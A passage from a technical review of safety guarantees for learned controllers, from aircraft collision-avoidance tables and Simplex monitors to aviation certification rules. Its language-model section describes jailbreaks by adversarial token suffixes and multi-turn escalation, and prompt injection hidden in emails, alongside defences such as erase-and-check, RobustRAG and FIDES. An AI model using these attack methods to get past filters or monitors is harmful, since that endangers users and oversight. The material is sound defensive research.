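The combined system agrees with the table at every entry, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the store larger. The check also removes most of the rounding-error problem, because it covers a finite list of inputs and a developer can repeat it on the aircraft's own computer. At the reported speed of 46 microseconds per input, checking all 36 million vertical entries would take about half an hour on the researchers' workstation.

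The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for an ACAS X table, which covers far more situations. At one byte per advisory, a plain list of all correct advisories would take about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both lists would be much smaller than the safety nets and give the same answers. A more compact format would reduce the vertical safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would also halve the plain list. Networks might still save memory at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion situations for each part of ACAS Xu. They acknowledge that the sizes they report do not carry over to a system that large.

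#### Grid points and the space between them

A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a table entry. The safety net rounds it to the nearest entry, whereas the original system interpolates the scores of neighbouring entries, so the two can give different advice. Suppose a turn scores 10 at a distance of 1,000 feet and 5 at 2,000 feet, while "clear of conflict" scores 4 and 6. At 1,600 feet, interpolation gives the turn 7 and "clear of conflict" 5.2, so the original system advises a turn. The safety net rounds to 2,000 feet, where "clear of conflict" has the higher score, and gives that advisory instead.

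An earlier study by Damour and colleagues (2021) proved agreement over continuous regions instead. They divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check that every advisory the network could give inside a box was consistent with the table. The store handled any box without a proof. The guarantee is stronger, but it covers only fixed speeds and a single value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Their networks used 122 to 218 MB, and the stored entries less than 0.2 MB.

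#### When the table is wrong

Agreement with a table proves that the network adds no errors at the table's entries, but it doesn't prove that the aircraft avoids collisions, because the table itself may be unsafe. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the ground truth, but the ACAS Xu tables did not prevent every collision in simulation and violated some of the Reluplex properties. Teuber and colleagues also cite a study that found the original proposal for ACAS X unsafe.

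A safety net is therefore most useful when independent evidence already supports the table. It could also make a direct proof easier, because its rounding leaves only a finite number of inputs. Bak and Tran's method, which searches backwards from collisions in a quantised system, should then apply to the network and the store together.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The cruise-control formula can also be checked while the car is driving. A run-time monitor can test each acceleration the network proposes and apply the brakes when it violates the formula. This removes the need to prove in advance that the network always satisfies the formula. The design is known as the Simplex architecture, and it combines a capable but unproven controller with a simple, proven one. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, and engineers have applied it to flight control and spacecraft.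 *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the architecture aims to limit the learned controller's authority rather than verify it.

#### When to switch

The monitor must approve an action only if the fallback will still be able to keep the system safe afterwards. Waiting to switch until the system becomes unsafe is not enough, because the fallback may need time and space to work. The car above needs 22.5 metres, so a monitor that waits until the gap is 5 metres would switch far too late.

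Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out the assumptions behind such a guarantee:

- The monitor never approves an action that violates the safety constraints.
- There is a set of states from which the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the system in the set, and the system starts there.
- The safety software operates within the limits for which its developers validated it.

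Under the assumptions of their first theorem, every action the system takes satisfies the constraints. To keep the system safe over time, the constraints must also require each approved action to leave the system in the set of states from the second assumption. Otherwise the network could take an action that is harmless in itself but leads to a state from which the fallback cannot recover.

#### Repeated attempts

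Some systems let the controller try again after a rejection. This is harmless if the monitor is always right, but many monitors rely on statistical tests, which sometimes err. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly approves an unsafe action 5% of the time. If a controller makes ten unsafe proposals and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty proposals, it is about 92%. This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious, since retrying until a proposal passes is a normal way to run a language-model planner.

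Their remedy is to fix a set of approved actions before looking at any proposal, and to limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The controller can then propose any number of actions, and a developer can replace it without redoing the safety argument. One way to construct the set is to estimate a region that contains the true state with high probability and approve only actions that are safe everywhere in it. The controller must be able to command the motors or brakes only through approved actions, and its outputs must not influence the approved set. The risks of the individual decisions still add up over a run.

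#### What the monitor can see

A monitor is only as reliable as its measurements. If a camera network estimates a gap of 40 metres when the true distance is 20, a monitor that uses the same estimate will approve an acceleration that causes a crash. Bansal and colleagues note that this is why safety standards prohibit the safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning outputs.

Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar and a classical algorithm. The detector provably finds any obstacle of height y at distance x if

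y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 0.7 metres high at 50 metres, but one 0.4 metres high only at 20. With braking of 5 metres per second squared and no delay, the car could safely drive at 80 kilometres per hour if all obstacles were at least as high as the first, but only at 51 if some were as low as the second. The guarantee therefore limits the speed. It also covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is.

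Perception Simplex can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop, so it can stop the car unnecessarily even when the learned components work. The newer design first returns the violated constraint to the learned planner so that the planner can produce another plan. It also lets the monitor use the learned lane detector, because obstacle detection does not depend on the lane detector's output. A wrong lane boundary could still cause the monitor to classify an obstacle in the car's path as outside it. The original guarantee covers faults in obstacle detection, so lane errors need a separate argument.

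Better software cannot remove every false alarm. In thick fog, an empty road and a stopped car might produce such similar sensor readings that no set of readings is more than 10 percentage points more likely in one case than the other. A monitor that lets the car continue at most 1% of the time when the road is blocked can then let it continue at most 11% of the time when the road is empty. It must therefore stop the car at least 89% of the time when the road is empty. Wan and colleagues prove this limit for any monitor that uses the same readings. Only a better sensor or more measurements can improve on it.

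### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Another way to handle poor measurements is to correct them before they reach the controller. For each estimate from the perception network, the method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* computes a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the system were in the riskiest of these states. For example, if the network reports a gap of 30 metres and the true gap could be anything from 22 to 35, the controller brakes as it would at 22.

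The researchers tested this in a driving simulator on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but in only 9 with the learned perception, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average.

The safety theorem holds only if the computed set contains the true state every time. But the sets come from a second neural network, trained on about 5,000 examples, and in a test only 91.2% of its sets contained the true state. The researchers attribute all 12 remaining failures to sets that missed the true state. The guarantee therefore still depends on an unproven network, though a different one.

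The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in every less risky one. That is plausible for braking but not for steering. A sharp right turn may save a car at the left edge of its lane, but it would take a car near the right edge off the road. If the set of possible states includes both edges, the method needs a better rule than choosing the riskiest state.

### Safety margins that shrink with evidence

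A large safety margin can serve as the fallback instead of a second controller. The system reduces the margin only when it has evidence that a smaller one is enough. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies this idea to a robot whose actual movements differ from its model's predictions.

A filter changes the robot's commands whenever they would make its predicted clearance from obstacles shrink too fast. Suppose the clearance is 2 metres and may shrink by at most half in one step. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the predicted clearance must be at least 1.3 metres, so the real clearance stays above 1 metre as long as the model's prediction is off by less than 0.3 metres.

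To test whether a smaller margin is sufficient, the robot keeps a score that starts at 1. In one example, the score rises by a factor of 1.05 after each step in which the error stays within the margin, and falls by a factor of 0.55 after each step in which it doesn't. If the true chance of exceeding the margin were 10%, the average factor would be

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1,

so the score would not tend to grow. The probability of it ever reaching 20 would then be at most 1/20, or 5%. A score of 20 is therefore good evidence that the chance was below 10% at some point. The robot gets there after 62 steps without an exceedance, and each exceedance adds about 12 more. It can check the score after every step without weakening the guarantee, which is not true of ordinary significance tests.

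The certificate applies only to the past, so it may not hold when a robot that collected its evidence in an open hall enters a narrow corridor. Trakas and colleagues therefore require a known limit on how much the risk can rise when the robot's position, commands or surroundings change. If that limit is too high, the robot returns to the large margin, which must be safe everywhere.

In a simulated maze, the best version cut the average margin by 48% and the travel time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. In 7.4% of steps, the clearance shrank faster than the rule allows, which never happened with the large margin. With the loosest limit on the rise in risk, the margin shrank by only 3% and the robot saved no time.

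The guarantee in this test is weak. It permits a 30% chance of breaking the rule at each step, and has a 20% chance of failing altogether. Breaking the rule doesn't necessarily cause a collision, but the paper's bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe region reaches 100% five steps after the first smaller margin could be used. Stricter settings would give a more useful bound but would take longer to certify.

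### Comparing the costs

| Design | What must hold for the network | Physical model | Fallback | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved envelope | every action is in the envelope | needed | only where the proof fails | building the envelope and retraining |
| Safety net | nothing, after a check of every entry | not needed to match the table | stored entries | memory, and rounding between entries |
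| Simplex | nothing | needed | proven controller | unnecessary interventions |
| Perception correction | its errors stay within computed sets | needed | controller that is safe with perfect perception | extra caution |
| Margins certified in operation | nothing | needed, with a limit on its error | largest margin | slow start, and more risk once margins shrink |

A wrong physical model can invalidate most of these guarantees even if the network has no fault. If a wet road reduces the car's maximum braking from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance it needs at a closing speed of 15 metres per second rises from 22.5 to 37.5 metres. An envelope or monitor designed for a dry road would allow a gap of 25 metres, which is too short for even full braking to prevent a collision.

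False alarms that are rare per check can still be frequent over a journey. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks stops the car about every 2.8 hours. On a motorway, an unexpected full stop is itself dangerous. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait for a person to take over, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its fallback has to be a working flight controller with its own safety proof.

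Safe actions can also leave a vehicle unable to finish its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most run-time filters check for collisions and road boundaries but don't check whether the car can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. A detour that passes every safety check may use up the energy the car needs to get home.

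## Language-model applications: certified filters, retrieval and access rules

The monitors and envelopes of the previous section limit what a network can do without proving anything about its internals. Most guarantees for applications built on large language models take the same approach. A typical application is an office assistant with four components. A filter accepts or rejects the user's request, a retriever fetches passages from the web or company files, and a language model writes an answer from the request and the passages. The model can also call tools that read email, send messages or make payments.

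Researchers have found ways to certify that a filter still flags a harmful request after small additions to its text, that an answer stays correct when a few retrieved passages are false, and that untrusted text cannot determine which tool runs. These guarantees protect against different attackers, so an application with one may still lack the others.

### Erase-and-check

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By 2023, attackers could make many models comply with a harmful request by adding a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to it. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

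If the filter flags a harmful prompt and an attacker adds at most d tokens to it, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original prompt, so the program rejects the altered one too. The masks against stickers on traffic signs work similarly, because one of them always hides everything the attacker added.

The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a harmful prompt of 16 tokens with 20 more added, and d = 20, the program has to check:

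- 21 versions if the additions are all at the end
- 531 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt
- about 55 billion if they can be scattered

The certified accuracy is simply the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, whatever the value of d. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, a general language model that they asked to judge each text, flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test prompts. (With so few prompts, its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%.)

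A filter that flags everything would have a perfect certificate, so the results on harmless prompts, which the certificate doesn't cover, matter as much. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If every check had an independent 0.1% chance of one, the program would reject 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 41% with 531. In the experiments, the errors were far from independent. DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened harmless prompts, still accepted 98.3% of harmless prompts when the program erased blocks of up to 30 tokens. This took 0.3 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor. Checking for scattered additions took much longer, at 28 seconds per prompt for only six erased tokens, even though the harmless prompts averaged about 14 tokens.

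### Rewording and long conversations

If an attacker rewords the harmful request, the original no longer appears among the shortened versions, so the certificate doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues left such changes to future work.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against synonym replacement, a narrow form of rewording. SmoothLLM (2023) applies randomised smoothing to the characters of a prompt. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack then fails with a certain probability. Both assumptions are about the attack, which the defender doesn't control, and an attack phrased as a fluent paraphrase may well still work after a few characters change. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*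 (2026) keeps the developer's instructions fixed and certifies only against changes to the user's query.

An attacker can also spread a request over several turns, starting with harmless questions and gradually escalating. Risk accumulates over the turns, as it does over the pictures in a taxiing run, so multiplying the worst cases for each turn soon gives a very low bound. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by sorting conversations into clusters. Staying within a cluster is usually safer than moving between clusters, so using the same worst case for every turn is too pessimistic. In the paper's example, each turn is at least 90% safe in the worst case, which gives a bound of 12% for 20 turns. If turns within a cluster are 98% safe and the conversation changes cluster only three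 times, at 70% each, the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%.

The results for real models are too weak to rely on. For GPT-4o, the bound was 55% after five turns and 32% after ten, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 51% and 28%. These bounds cover only changes of up to five characters to each message. When Liu and colleagues ran a gradually escalating attack, GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of ten-turn conversations, well above the bound, but they acknowledge that the bound gives no formal guarantee against such an attack. The term "certified" also overstates the result, because the method needs worst cases over all conversations in a cluster, but the program only estimates these from 100 samples per cluster. The clusters come from 500 safe conversations, which may look nothing like an attack.

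### Text that arrives through tools

A filter on the user's request doesn't check an email that the assistant opens later. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in such a text, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Filtering the email too would not solve the problem, because "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary request that is dangerous only because of who wrote it. The application therefore has to track where each text came from.

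### Answers that survive a few false passages

Retrieved passages can also contain false information. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of retrieved text. RobustRAG limits how much any one passage can influence the answer. It usually retrieves ten passages, asks the model for a separate answer from each, and combines the answers.

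For multiple-choice questions, the method takes a majority vote, with one vote per retrieved passage. An attacker who gets one false passage into the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, leaving nine genuine votes. If these split 6 to 3, the false vote can narrow the margin to 6 to 4 at most, so the answer is certified. If they split 5 to 4, the false vote can produce a tie, so the answer is not certified.

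Free-form answers are harder to combine because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and asks the model to answer the question from those keywords alone. With ten answers and the usual settings, a keyword has to occur in at least two of them. One false passage therefore cannot introduce a word that no genuine answer contains or remove a word that two genuine answers share. It can only affect whether a word that occurs in exactly one genuine answer is kept. If there are three such words, eight sets of keywords are possible, and the certifier runs the model on each. The question gets a certificate if all eight final answers are correct.

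With one false passage in ten, Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a certified accuracy of 71% on multiple-choice questions about current events, and an accuracy of 81% without an attack. On short-answer questions about current events, its certified accuracy was only 38%, and its accuracy without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. Under actual prompt-injection attacks on the short-answer task, RobustRAG answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for the undefended model. The gap between the certified 38% and the measured 72% suggests that the proof may be very loose, or that a better attack may exist. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary retrieval, depending on the task and the method. Each dataset had at most 100 questions.

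The certificate assumes a limit on the number of false passages. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. If useful genuine passages don't outnumber the false ones, even a person couldn't find the answer from the passages alone. When five of the ten passages were false, certified accuracy was zero.

Like certified accuracy for images, these figures are measured on a test set with known answers, so they don't guarantee a correct answer to a new question. The isolation also works only if each separate call to the model can only return text. If the model could send an email while reading a single passage, a malicious passage could cause harm before the vote.

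*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to passages that the search engine ranks highly, and its guarantee holds with high probability. Xiang and colleagues had ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it, so *ReliabilityRAG*'s guarantee is most convincing where the ranking is hard to influence. *PRA-RAG* (2026) bounds how far false passages can shift the meaning of the combined text, but focuses on false information rather than hidden instructions.

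### Rules about who may choose an action

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that once an assistant with tools has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper says general-purpose assistants are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommends restricting what they can do.

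One such restriction divides the work between two models. As described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026), the first plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, while the second reads that text but has no tools and can only return values. CaMeL (2025) develops this idea by having the planning model write a program for the task. It also labels data by origin and refuses to pass data with the wrong label to a sensitive tool. FIDES, presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025), also combines the two-model split with data labels.

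FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the other lists the people who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks two rules:

1. Only trusted data may have influenced the decision to take a consequential action.
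2. Information may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the last three emails to be sent to a colleague. The planning model calls the email tool, but FIDES stores the untrusted text under a name such as "emails-0" and gives the planner only the name. The planner calls the second model to summarise "emails-0", which produces "summary-0", and then sends "summary-0" to the colleague. An instruction hidden in one of the emails can't change the recipient or start another action, because the instruction never reaches the planner.

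The hidden instruction can still affect the summary. Costa and colleagues point out that it could make the second model return an empty summary. The developer can also require the content to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send any summaries of untrusted emails.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that the emails request, the planner has to know whether they request one. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which limits the email's influence on the plan to one bit. The email's sender can then decide whether an entry appears and what it contains, but can't trigger a payment. Garby says that systems of this kind often relax their own guarantee to remain usable, and that a reviewer should examine these relaxations.

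#### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant without the rules. With the rules in force, no attacks succeeded against either that assistant or FIDES. The benchmark's scoring did record a few successes, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspection, for example because the rules permitted the action. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

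| Assistant | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary assistant under the same rules. But it completes about 34 points fewer than the unprotected assistant. Some of this loss is due to the model, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures are intended. Several banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid however good the model is.

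The rules themselves prevented the attacks from succeeding, so a more cunning text would not have helped the attacker. This protection depends on correct labels, which were easy to assign in the test because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company that sets up such a system has to decide which sources to trust without knowing where the attacks will come from.

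The formal guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can see the order of the tool calls may still infer something about the confidential data that influenced them. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the assistant has read anything confidential.

#### A machine-checked theorem

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, asks what an injection makes an assistant reveal beyond what it would reveal anyway. If an assistant already sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, a hidden instruction to send the calendar discloses nothing extra. Dongol therefore compares each assistant with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real assistant counts as secure if it leaks only what the imaginary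 one could also leak.

By the main theorem, an assistant is secure, however readily its model obeys injections, if a monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could use by the time the assistant first reads untrusted text. This holds provided that each injection makes a single tool call and that neither secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof.

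Dongol also proved some plausible designs insecure. Withdrawing the tool after the assistant has read the email but before it reads a secret is too late, because the assistant's memory may already contain other secrets. Asking the user to confirm each message can also fail if the confirmation allows the next message whatever its content, because an injected message can be sent under that confirmation and leak private data. Confirming the exact text prevents that leak, but an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether the private data equals the confirmed text.

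The theorem requires a plan that is fixed before the assistant reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't apply to the ordinary assistant in the table above, whose model chooses each call as it goes along. It also covers only leaks and doesn't rule out an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. A monitor that blocks every call is secure by this definition, which is why Dongol recommends checking separately whether the assistant can still do its job.

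### Which guarantees apply to current models

The proofs behind erase-and-check, RobustRAG and FIDES do not depend on the language model's weights, so they still hold if a developer uses a 2026 model in any of these designs. The measured figures do not apply to a newer model, and most of them come from models that are now old.

| Guarantee | Models tested | What to measure again for a new model |
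|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Llama 2 and DistilBERT, as filters | harmful prompts flagged, if the new model is the filter |
| Bounds over several turns | up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | the bounds themselves |
| RobustRAG | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 | certified accuracy |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, o1 | completed tasks |
| Dongol's theorem | none, since it covers a class of model behaviour | completed tasks |

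The access rules are the easiest to transfer to another model. They are designed to hold even if the model obeys any instruction it reads, so a more capable model can complete more tasks without weakening them. RobustRAG takes more care to transfer. Its keyword method needs only the model's text output, but another version adds up next-token probabilities, which the supplier may not reveal. RobustRAG's certification also requires the model to always give the same answer to the same input.

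### A privacy guarantee weakened by filters

All these designs add software around a model, and such software can also undermine a guarantee the model already has. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much one record in the training data can affect the trained model. Adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε (about 2.7 for ε = 1), plus a very small additive term. A common training method achieves this by limiting each record's influence and adding noise.

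Before training, developers usually remove near-duplicates from the data, which should help privacy because models tend to memorise repeated text. But this filtering makes the records depend on one another. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 pictures to a training set, each a near-duplicate of one target picture but not of the others. The filter removes nearly all of them if the target is in the data and none if it isn't. Adding or removing a single record therefore changes about 256 records in the set used for training, while the privacy proof covers a change of only one.

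They then measured how reliably an attacker could tell from the trained model whether the target had been present. When the stated ε was 1, 1.5 and 3, the true value was at least 7.5, 17 and 22 respectively. An ε of 7.5 gives a factor of about 1,800, compared with 2.7 for the stated ε of 1. The theorem about the training method still holds, but it applies to the filtered data, while the people whose privacy is at stake are in the data as collected.

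Filters on a model's output can also leak data. Some systems block any text that matches their training data, so a refusal to complete a text is evidence that the text is in that data. In a simulation, Debenedetti and colleagues recovered about 90% of 1,000 secret keys this way. They had put the keys only in the filter's list, not in the model's training data, so even a perfectly private model would not have prevented the leak.

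A third kind of filter looks for attacks by comparing each query with those of other users. An attacker can submit a picture and see whether the system rejects it as a repeat. In a test with 2,000 pictures, this method identified without error which ones other users had submitted. Erase-and-check avoids this particular leak because it examines each prompt on its own. For training data, Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that a privacy guarantee is correct only if the analysis covers the removal of duplicates as well as the training.

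## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

When approving an aircraft, an authority starts from the harm the whole aircraft could cause and works down to its parts. A robustness certificate concerns only one part, so a developer who wants to use it as evidence for approval has to connect it to a hazard.

### From a hazard to a requirement

Aviation has the most explicit procedure. Engineers list everything the system does and ask what would happen if each function stopped working or, often worse, gave a wrong result without warning. They do this for every phase of flight and grade each failure by its worst effect. The grade sets a maximum failure rate and a design assurance level (DAL), which determines how strict the development process must be. European and US guidance for large aeroplanes uses roughly this scale:

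| Worst effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

The engineers then pass requirements down to the components. Suppose leaving the runway while taxiing counts as a major failure, so it may happen at most once in 100,000 hours. If an independent monitor catches all but one in a thousand dangerous position estimates, the perception network may produce at most one every 100 hours. Without the monitor, the limit for the network is one every 100,000 hours, so the same network could be acceptable in one aircraft and unacceptable in another.

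In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure for a hypothetical system similar to the one on the taxiing aircraft. The system uses three cameras, on the nose and both wings, to steer an aircraft to the centre line after touchdown, and they assumed that it needs level A. They looked for failures in the whole system, its perception subsystems and the networks inside those. They argue that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for such applications, because its interactions with other components and the environment are hard to predict. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy.

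### Why a certified radius is not a failure rate

Suppose a certificate guarantees an acceptable position estimate for every picture in some set. Let N be the number of pictures per hour, q the chance that a picture lies outside the set, and b the chance that such a picture leads to the hazard. The expected number of hazardous events per hour is then

N × q × b.

The certified radius does not appear in this formula, but a larger radius makes q smaller, by an amount that depends on the camera, the weather and the airport. The taxiing network processes 3,600 pictures an hour. If one picture in a million lies outside the set, the network processes such a picture about once in 278 hours. At a rainier airport, where the rate might be one in a thousand, the same network with the same certificate would process 3.6 of them an hour.

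If b is unknown, the safe assumption is that it equals 1. Then q must be below about three in a billion to meet the target of one event in 100,000 hours. Only observation can support such a figure. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The developer would therefore need 300,000 hours of taxiing, or 34 years without a break, in which no picture fell outside the set. Meeting the target for catastrophic failures would take about 340,000 years.

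The monitor changes this calculation more than any improvement in the radius could. If the network is allowed to give a dangerous estimate once in 100 hours, 300 hours without one are enough. The developer also has to show that the monitor works, for example by having it catch all of about 3,000 dangerous estimates, and that it doesn't tend to fail on the same images as the network.

Certified accuracy can't supply q either, because test pictures are rarely a random sample of what the camera will record in service.

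### EASA's concept paper

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a non-binding concept paper on what it expects of machine-learning components. Its second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the usual software standards are not enough. Developers of aircraft software normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise. A neural network carries out nearly the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

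Conventional development follows a V: down one side from system requirements to code, then up the other side with a check at each stage. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V for the learning. In outline, the steps in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) are:

1. Set requirements for the system and derive those for the learned component.
2. Collect and manage the data.
3. Train the model and verify the learning process.
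4. Turn the model into the program that will run on the aircraft, and verify that program.
5. Have the data and the learning checked independently.
6. Check the requirements of the component, then those of the system.

The fourth step deals with differences between a network and its running code. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the developer must document every conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. Changing the on-board computer requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds.

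#### Generalisation and robustness

The concept paper calls for a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. For example, if the taxiing network makes no dangerous error on a million independent test pictures, its error rate is at most three in a million with 95% confidence, or about one error in 93 hours of taxiing. This bound is almost low enough if the system includes the monitor described above, but would have to be about a thousand times lower without it. The bound holds only if future pictures come from the same source as the test pictures.

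The developer has to show that the network is robust, meaning that it meets its performance targets in all foreseeable conditions, including adverse ones, and withstands noise and other small changes to the input. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the usual evidence is extensive tests on varied data together with theoretical analysis, which can include robustness guarantees, so a certificate is one of several acceptable kinds of evidence.

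EASA also studied proofs directly in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The project found that formal methods can help assess stability and robustness for some of the objectives, but it did not recommend a particular method or tool. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods meet the objectives. Christensen and colleagues read the concept paper more strictly, arguing that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy it because no finite test set covers a large input space. They offer their lookup-table safety nets as an alternative. Their argument works for a table with a finite number of entries, but no available method covers the whole input space of a camera, so a rule that required such coverage would exclude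 every vision network.

### European rules and a joint standard, both unfinished

EASA is turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

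A third issue of the concept paper is also a proposal. EASA (2026) released it in June, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

The technical detail is to come from a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. In August 2025 the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the European half of the committee's work, still shows the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

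*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, describes a narrow first version of the standard. It covers only networks that learn from labelled data before they enter service and do not change afterwards. Developers still have to carry out the hazard assessment, and if it calls for level A or B, they can't use the standard. Information security is outside its scope, so it does not address deliberate attacks, which many robustness certificates were designed to guard against.

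The standard treats the models and the data processing around them as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". A developer who follows it has to consider cropping and rescaling together with the network, which removes one of the gaps found in vehicle perception. The slides are less clear about error rates. Aviation engineers don't normally give software a failure rate, because it doesn't wear out, and instead judge only whether it meets its requirements. The slides apply this rule to a deployed model, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at certain thresholds. These two positions are compatible if the requirement is a permitted error rate, but someone then has to fit that rate into the system's failure target.

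### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. An applicant and the FAA agree in an "issue paper" on how to show that a particular product meets the existing regulations. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends starting with less critical functions and with networks that stop learning before they enter service.

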